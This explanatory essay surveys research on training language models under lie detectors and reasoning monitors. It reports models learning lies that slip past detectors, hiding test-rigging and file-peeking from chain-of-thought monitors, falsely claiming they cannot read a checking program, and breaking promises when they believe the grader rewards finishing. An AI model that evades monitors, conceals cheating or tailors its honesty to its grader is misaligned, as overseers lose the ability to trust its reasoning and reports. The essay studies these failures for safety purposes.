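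A stronger KL penalty also reduced deception. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0 to 0.5 cut deception under GRPO from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, β mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference. At very low values of β, the answers became repetitive because the model had learned a narrow formula that got lies past the detector.

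The incentive to lie came from the simulated rater, which preferred any lie it did not detect. Training without a detector would have made that incentive even stronger. The weak detectors changed the kind of lie the models told. These lies nearly always scored below the threshold used in the labelling, but many scored well above true answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Ecuador's ghost firms similarly stayed below a threshold by issuing receipts for just under $5,000.

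### The average lie and the lies that pass

Simple deterrence predicts far more honesty than this. A liar who cannot adapt earns 2 when the detector misses the lie and −1 when it catches it. At a detection rate of p, the average is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

The truth earns 1, which is more than a lie earns on average whenever p is above 1/3. The truth condition gives the same threshold. The truth earns 1 less than an undetected lie and a caught lie earns 3 less, so F is 1, L is 2 and F/(F + L) is 1/3.

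Cundy and Gleave's detectors caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, so the truth should have been the better choice almost throughout. They examined three of the trained models closely, on 100 questions each:

| Method | Detection rate | Average reward for a lie in the labelled pairs | Pairs in which the rater prefers the lie | Lies among the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
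| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

In the first row, the average lie earned much less than the truth, and the rater preferred the truth in most pairs. The model still lied because its own lies were harder to detect than average. The detector caught 57% of ready-made lies, but if it caught only 5% of the lies the model had learned to tell, those lies would earn 1.85. Under GRPO, lying persisted until the detection rate reached roughly 70%, about twice the rate that simple deterrence requires. The model resembled the skilled liar who lowers the detection rate from p to s, except that it acquired the skill during training.

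If a model lied exactly as often as the rater preferred lies, its share of lies would fall in a straight line from 73% with no detector to 12% with a perfect one. Cundy and Gleave found that DPO models stayed much closer to this line than GRPO models did. DPO seems to have learned how often the rater preferred lies, but very little about which lies it preferred.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found the same contrast more generally. Monitors with random errors deterred misconduct about as well as expected rewards predict, while similarly accurate monitors did worse if a model could learn their errors.

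### Too few undetected lies to learn from

This makes it harder to explain why accurate detectors worked. When a detector catches 95% of lies, an undetected lie still gets a reward of 2, so a model that could reliably find lies the detector misses would get the most reward by telling them.

Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that the labelled pairs contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what distinguishes them from detected ones. Each of the 58,500 pairs includes one lie. A detector that catches 57% of lies leaves about 25,000 undetected, one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900, and one that catches 99% leaves fewer than 600.

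They tested the idea with a second reward model, which learned from the actual rewards instead of the rater's partly random choices. It recognised about 70% of the undetected lies when the detector caught 60%, about 35% when the detector caught 88%, and almost none when the detector caught nearly everything. With this reward model, GRPO needed a detection rate about 15 percentage points higher to produce honest models, which supports the explanation.

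When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model's recognition of undetected lies rose only from 35% to 55%, while the trained model's deception rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the increase in recognition can explain the increase in deception by itself. Perhaps the reward model doesn't need to recognise most undetected lies, because under GRPO the trained model can repeat the few kinds that score well.

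If the explanation is broadly right, some lies would still have earned more reward than honesty under the accurate detectors, but training didn't find them. Training with a reward model that learns from fewer examples might find them.

### Random checks and false alarms

If experts checked answers at random, there would be no such pattern to learn, and the threshold of 1/3 would apply unchanged. But random checks take more work. Suppose that 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, experts would have to judge 3,000 answers to find the 300 lies needed for a basic detector. If that detector catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of true answers, the experts then have another 15,000 answers to review, for a total of 18,000.

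If the experts instead checked 18,000 answers at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average reward for lying would be 1.55. They would have to check more than 40,000 answers to catch more than a third of the lies. The detector therefore saves them over half of the work, as long as the model does not learn where the detector makes mistakes.

Developers could save still more by leaving the experts out once they have built the detector, and giving every flagged answer −1 whether or not it is true. If the detector flags a share q of true answers, the truth then earns 1 − 2q on average and beats an ordinary lie when

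3p − 2q > 1

With p at 0.998 and q at 0.25, the left-hand side is about 2.5, which easily satisfies the condition. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary trials, this cheaper scheme worked about as well as the original at detection rates up to 90%, but deception rose again at higher rates, where false alarms became common. They suggest the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what sets off the detector. One unusually deceptive model accounts for part of the rise, so the rise may have been due to chance.

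### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up from the same organisation, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that the cheaper scheme and the original led to similar rates of undetected lies, even when the detector wrongly flagged up to half of the true answers.

They mainly wanted to know whether larger models would become better at evading the detector. They trained Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, using a method closely related to GRPO, and adjusted β during training so that every model moved about equally far from its starting point. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the labelled pairs, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and 14% of the largest model's.

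When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models became better at rewarding the lies it missed. But larger starting models also told fewer of these lies, and the KL penalty kept the trained models close to them. Across the experiments, how deceptive the starting model was and how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies usually mattered about equally. The KL penalty therefore preserves a model's initial honesty, but would do little to make a deceptive model honest.

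A rate of 14% is still high, and Hollinsworth and colleagues ran few experiments with the largest model. The detector also has to be trained on the kind of answers it will judge. When they trained it on ready-made answers and then applied it to answers that the models had written, it flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's true answers when set to catch a high share of lies. Both studies used a formula in place of human raters, and every pair of answers contained one lie and one truth, so the exact thresholds will probably differ in commercial training.

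### Rewards for taking a claim back

A detector can also flag a model's errors and give the model a chance to correct them. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Goodfire, used this method with Google's Gemma-3-12B to try to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question. A typical answer contains about 65 claims that somebody could check.
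2. One detector locates the claims, and another estimates from the model's activations whether each is false.
3. The model looks again at each flagged claim, decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. Two further detectors score the results, one for retractions and one for corrections.

A good correction could earn up to 0.95. The researchers scaled the reward for retractions down to about two-thirds of that, since withdrawing a claim is easier than replacing it with a true one. The model therefore gained by admitting an error, as participants did when Bigoni and colleagues paid cartel members to report. Self-report fine-tuning also trained a model to admit falsehoods, but by having it imitate prepared admissions.

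Hallucinations fell by 58%. The paper's detailed results, averaged over three training runs, show where the reduction came from:

| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, left to write without interruption | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with retractions and corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after subtracting the claims that these put right | 7.4 | 13 points |

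Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes when left alone. The 35 points arise because the model's earlier text influences what it writes next, so it makes fewer false claims after correcting one. Much of that effect needs no training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, reports that the original model achieved a 24.9% reduction in the same way once the detectors marked where to insert corrections.

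The last 13 points are a net figure, because the model also gave up true claims. Roughly one flag in seven was a false alarm. Before training, the model kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the detector wrongly flagged, and afterwards it kept almost none. Training rewarded only retractions and corrections, so giving up a flagged claim was the best response whether or not the claim was true.

### False claims and lies

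A hallucination need not be a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending that someone else accept it. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is inaccurate but not dishonest.

Ren and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy by first putting each model under pressure to answer falsely about a fact, then asking it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. Models trained with more computation gave more accurate neutral answers but were no more honest under pressure. The method treats consistent answers as a sign of belief, but *Telling FIBS* (2026) cautions that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something.

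Prasad and colleagues compared Gemma's claims with what a stronger model found on the web, not with what Gemma believed. Some of the claims may have come close to lies, since the detectors could often identify false but confident statements from Gemma's activations. But Gemma had no misdeed to hide. The deceptive answers in Cundy and Gleave's study are more like lies because the model's instructions contained the true facts, although the study counted an answer as deceptive if it contradicted those facts, whether or not the model intended to deceive. The fall in hallucinations is good evidence that a detector can help a model correct itself, but weaker evidence about how a detector affects a model that lies.

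### Reading a frozen copy

Gemma could still have cheated by writing bad corrections that scored well. A model can fool a detector that reads its activations by changing either what it writes or the activations behind the same words. Prasad and colleagues blocked the second route by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and having the scoring detectors read the copy's activations.

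That left the first route open. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read only the original model, and training with GRPO still produced lies that passed. Yet Gemma's corrections did improve. Given one attempt at each correctly flagged false claim, it corrected or properly withdrew 56% of them, up from 21%. A stronger model with web search judged the corrections, so the result does not depend on the detectors' own scores. However, the same model had labelled the detectors' training data, so its judgments would not reveal any errors it shared with the detectors. The researchers also checked results by hand.

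The rewards may explain the difference between the studies. Cundy and Gleave's model could receive twice as much reward for an undetected lie as for the truth. Gemma received no more reward for a false correction than for a true one, so training put less pressure on it to find the detector's weaknesses. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still lead a model to find them.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) later tested this kind of scoring on a misdeed much like peeking at a toy. The researchers gave a model arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target number, and told it not to open a file that contained the target. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a penalty from the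 reward based on how strongly the model's activations indicated cheating, peeking almost stopped, and the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly.

This worked whether the penalty came from the model's own activations or from a frozen model's. When training could directly adjust the activations behind the score, however, the original detector's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, not much better than guessing. In the other versions, including the frozen one, it was between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly trained detector reached an accuracy of at least 0.97 in every version, so the signs of cheating had shifted but were still detectable.

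The model in this experiment could earn the full reward without opening the file if it noticed that the target was always the lowest number in the range the puzzle gave. Whiting and Mowrer's rats also had a second, safe route to their food.

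## Penalties that conflict with the reward for the task

A monitor that reads a language model's chain of thought can catch cheating that the answer conceals. For example, a model that has to write a program that passes a set of tests might mention in its reasoning a plan to rig them. A developer who lowers the model's score for this is penalising an unprompted admission, because a model that rigs the tests without mentioning the plan keeps its full score.

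In some earlier studies, models under this kind of penalty kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, while in others their reasoning stayed readable. In 2026, four AI safety researchers proposed that the outcome depends on whether the penalty conflicts with the reward for the task.

### Rewards for the answer and for the reasoning

Their framework divides the reward into two parts. One depends only on the final output, for example on whether the program passes its tests. It shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever work produces a good output. The other depends only on the text of the reasoning and shapes that text. The researchers assume that the text describes the computation fairly well before training, since models tend to write out the critical steps of a hard problem. The question is whether the text can still describe the computation when both rewards apply.

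| Relation | Reward for the output | Reward for the reasoning | Can high-scoring text describe the computation? | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Passing tests, which takes cheating | Penalty for mentioning the cheating | No | Harder |
| Orthogonal | Passing tests, which takes cheating | Bonus for writing in capital letters | Yes, in capitals | None |
| Aligned | Correct answer | Penalty for flawed steps | Yes, and sound steps also improve the answer | Easier |

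The middle row shows that pressure on the reasoning is not harmful in itself, because a model that has to write in capitals can still state in its reasoning that it is about to cheat.

Whether a penalty conflicts with the reward for the task depends partly on whether the model can do the task. If it can write a program that works, it can pass the tests and avoid the penalty while describing its work truthfully. If the task is too hard, it can pass the tests only by cheating, and once it has cheated, it can avoid the penalty only by staying silent about it.

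### Coin flips and backdoors

The researchers tested the framework on two tasks. In one, the model had to follow a sequence of coin flips and work out the coin's final state. A model that writes "tails, heads, tails" as it goes lets a monitor follow every step. When the researchers penalised long reasoning, the model used abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was tracking. The task involved no misdeed to hide, so a developer who only wants shorter and cheaper reasoning can also make it harder to check.

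The other task involved putting a backdoor, a hidden way past a program's security, into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In both tasks, the researchers classified each pair of rewards as conflicting, orthogonal or aligned before training models on it. Monitoring became much less effective under conflicting rewards and remained effective under the other two kinds.

Sorting the rewards before seeing the results makes this a fair test of the framework, but both tasks were simple enough to sort confidently. A commercial training run mixes many tasks, and its developers may not know which ones the model can complete honestly.

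The researchers also found that conflicting rewards were consistently harder to optimise. They attribute this to the model's tendency to write down what it is doing, which only strong pressure can overcome. That would explain why some earlier studies found no concealment even though the rewards encouraged it. It also means a short trial without concealment is weak evidence that a longer run would have none.

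### How common honest success is at the start

The framework predicts when concealment is a danger, but not how fast it will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a formula for that, inspired by population genetics. With each batch of training, a behaviour gains

κη × π × Ā

in log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it. Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far their average reward lies above the average for the group, after scaling, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour spreads quickly if it is both well rewarded and already common.

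The formula can be applied to the programming example. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 and mentioning the cheating costs 1. These are the shares of attempts by an able model and a weak one before the penalty takes effect:

| Behaviour | Reward | Able model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and mentions it | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | 20% | 1% |
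| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 15% | 34% |

Honest solutions and silent cheating earn the same reward, so which grows faster depends only on their starting shares. Honest solutions gain log-weight four times as fast as silent cheating in the capable model, but silent cheating gains it five times as fast as honest solutions in the weak model. Open cheating declines in both models, and a developer who reads only the reasoning sees the same improvement in each.

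The penalty is worth having for the able model, because without it open cheating would also earn 1 and, as the most common behaviour, would spread fastest. The calculation simplifies a good deal by treating the four behaviours as separate, when in a real model a change in one affects the others. But it gives a developer a reason to check, before adding a penalty, how often the model already succeeds honestly.

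### Penalties that spill over

Penalising only a model's final output can still change its reasoning. In 2025 another group of researchers found this effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and called it feedback spillover.

In the simplest experiment, the model learned which of several objects set off a detector and had to deduce whether a new object would. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the explanation given with the answer. The word also became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared from it. This alone is not alarming, because a model can reason about the same thing in other words.

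In a second experiment, the model had to calculate the size of an island on a grid and submit its answer to a checking program, which it could open and edit. The researchers had replaced the program's stored answer with a wrong one, so the model could succeed only by cheating, either by reading the stored answer or by tampering with the program.

- In one version, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the program's label for the stored answer, in the output. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning as well. The model still read the stored answer, and succeeded as often as before.
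- In another version, a second language model judged whether the output talked about reading the checking program, and the researchers penalised the model when it did. The output and the reasoning both mentioned it less. In most attempts, the model also showed signs of concealment, such as claiming that it could not read the program when it was doing so in the same turn.

The false claims are the most troubling result, because they appeared only in runs with the penalty. The model began to make a false statement about cheating after the researchers penalised a true one.

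One likely cause is that the reasoning comes first and influences the output. When the reasoning leaves out the checking program, the output tends to leave it out too, and training strengthens both. The same parameters also produce the reasoning and the output, so a change in one can carry over to the other. In the detector puzzle, the researchers tried using one model for the reasoning and another for the output. This sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs.

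The researchers caution that these were toy tasks and that the runs with a judge were short, at 10,000 attempts. In those runs, the model's success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. One of the researchers later continued a run to 40,000 attempts. Its success rate reached 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, while the judge's penalty score for the reasoning fell to 0.05. Concealment may therefore reduce a model's success rate less as training goes on, though a single run cannot establish that. Since the island task had no honest solution, the experiment cannot show whether the model would have chosen one.

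### Signs of cheating inside the model

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 conference paper, compares ordinary programming problems, which a model can solve honestly, with a version of the island task in which only cheating earns the reward. Open models trained with a reward for the task and a penalty from a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide cheating on both tasks. The availability of an honest solution is therefore not enough to prevent concealment. One possible reason, based on the Beam formula, is that a model may cheat more often than it succeeds honestly at the start of training.

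Linear probes, which are simple detectors that read the models' activations, still caught a high share of the cheating after the monitor of the written reasoning had stopped working. That is useful only if the probes also clear most honest work, and a high catch rate does not guarantee this.

The penalty in these experiments was based only on the text, so training put no direct pressure on the probes. Such direct pressure ruined the original detector in the experiment by Fel and colleagues. A developer therefore has good reason to keep at least one detector out of the reward and use it only for checking.

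### Siding with the grader

Even a penalty that fits the task perfectly can leave it unclear what the model has learned. If the grader (the program that scores a model in training) rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

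They began with harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks:

1. They generated thousands of invented documents, including blog posts and internal memos, in which the grader preferred one style and somebody else, such as the company's leadership, preferred the other.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
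3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the styles they used.

If the model follows the grader, the copies should differ in the direction the grader supposedly prefers. The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another party's, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

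They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set other parties against each other, the models' preferences changed much less over the run. The trend was clear on some kinds of programming task and mixed on others.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the two were reversed. These are the shares of trials in which the model broke its promise:

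| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believes that the grader rewards finishing the task instead of honesty, the odds that it breaks a promise are about twice as high in the early version and about 68 times as high in the late one. A developer who tested the late version only while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have found it fairly trustworthy, and more so than the early version. Similarly, the dogs in Kaminski's study left the food alone more often when the light was on.

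A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues examined several possible explanations, including that the late version had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change.

The study did not penalise any model for lying, so it is only indirect evidence about punishment. But it suggests how a penalty could fail even when rewards do not conflict. Højmark and colleagues point out that penalising a model that follows its grader may change only the model's belief about what the grader rewards in that setting. They cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

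Rewarding a model for cheating may make its behaviour depend more on the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b after training that rewarded cheating on tests. In one comparison of programming styles, swapping the grader's preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the retrained version's by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

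Reinforcement learning does not seem to have this effect on every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, but it is a reason not to assume the o3 result holds generally. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right.

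### Traits that spread without a reward

Nobody set out to reward o3 for following its grader. A trait can spread without a reward of its own if it tends to occur in responses that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that an observer can read from the model's responses, the equation reduces to

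change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait in a response and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. Suppose that half of a model's responses show a trait. If an update makes those responses 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05, and the trait's share rises from 50% to 55%. The equation makes no reference to why the responses scored well.

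Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with four answer options and a hint from a user, rewarding it only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. This is probably because copying such hints in training scores at least 50%, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model that is bad at the arithmetic gets more reward by copying.

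A penalty for caught lies can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the grader can check 80% of tasks. On those, a truthful answer gets a reward of 1 and a lie gets 0, and on the rest the rewards are reversed.

| What the model does | Average reward when the grader can check 80% of tasks | Average reward when it can check all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0.8 | 1 |
| Always lies | 0.2 | 0 |
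| Tells the truth only where the grader can check | 1 | 1 |

When the grader can check only some tasks, training favours a model that adapts to the grader over an honest one, even though honesty earns more reward on most tasks. This advantage depends on the model being able to distinguish the tasks the grader can check from those it can't. A model that cannot distinguish them does best by always telling the truth.

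Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Task variety may be one such pressure. A separate trick for each task becomes less useful as the number of tasks grows, but attending to the grader helps in all of them. Honesty also works across many tasks if the grader rewards it in nearly all of them.

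When the grader can check everything, honesty and attention to the grader earn the same reward (right-hand column), so the reward favors neither. By the Beam formula, whichever was more common at the start should widen its lead. If so, penalties for lying are safer for a model that is already mostly honest than for one that earlier training has taught to look for whatever the grader wants.
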